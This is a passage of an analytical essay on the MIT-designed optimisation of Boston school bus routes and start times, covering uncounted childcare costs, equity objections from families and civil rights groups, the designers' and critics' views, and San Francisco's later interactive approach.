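A rough calculation shows how much an uncounted cost can matter. By the designers' figures, removing 50 buses saved almost $5 million a year, or about $100,000 per bus. Suppose that moving a 300-pupil school's start time from 9:30 to 7:15 saves one bus. If a third of the families then need 2 hours and 15 minutes of extra after-school care on each of 180 school days, the district saves about $2.50 for each hour of care those families need. Care usually costs more than that, so the move could be a net loss even though the optimiser counts it as a gain. Some families would save on care before school, but working out the balance requires knowing the families' working hours.

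The survey hadn't settled this either, because it asked people to rate start times, not how hard it would be for them to change. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that it did not show whether richer and poorer families wanted different times for their younger children because of their work. This issue became one of the main objections to the plan. Members of the MIT team noticed that most critics at the meeting came from wealthier areas, but two civil rights organisations, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households had less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust.

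### The designers and their critics

Bertsimas and colleagues write that the district delayed the plan to allow more time for adjusting its weights and constraints. They call the families' concerns legitimate and say that the model can include them as further goals. They also hope that such tools will free decisions from the "political whims of special interest groups". Bertsimas was blunter in 2019, when he and his two colleagues became finalists for an operations research prize. According to K-12 Dive, he said, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." He has a financial interest in the method, as his company was in talks with almost 30 districts about using it, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*.

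Joichi Ito, also at MIT, thought that people would have accepted the plan if they had understood its goals. Goodman agrees that better explanations might have helped, but thinks too many families might have rejected the change however good the explanation. The consultation reached about 10,000 people but didn't show them what would happen to their own schedules or let them try the model. Families also had no procedure for challenging the result. In her view, the public blamed the algorithm for a failure of the political process.

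The designers are right that penalising disruption in the score could have produced a more acceptable plan. But they could add that penalty only after people had complained about the disruption, which supports Goodman's argument for showing families a draft. The district did keep the new bus routes, which changed nobody's working day and, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, reduced the fleet by 7%.

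Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian on start times in San Francisco. In Lian's summary of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, policymakers understand the goals but can't solve the optimisation problem, while researchers have the opposite difficulty, so the team built a system that both could use together. San Francisco introduced new start times at all 133 of its schools in 2021, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). A district can therefore carry out such a change, but the two cities differ in too many ways to credit the interactive method alone, and we can't infer from adoption how families felt about the result.

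Boston could have made its plan less disruptive by giving more weight to stability. But as Goodman points out, that would have made the plan less equitable, because the old times favoured some groups over others. The families who gained from the old timetable and those who lost from it would have had to agree on that weight, and the district published the new times only nine months before they were due to begin.
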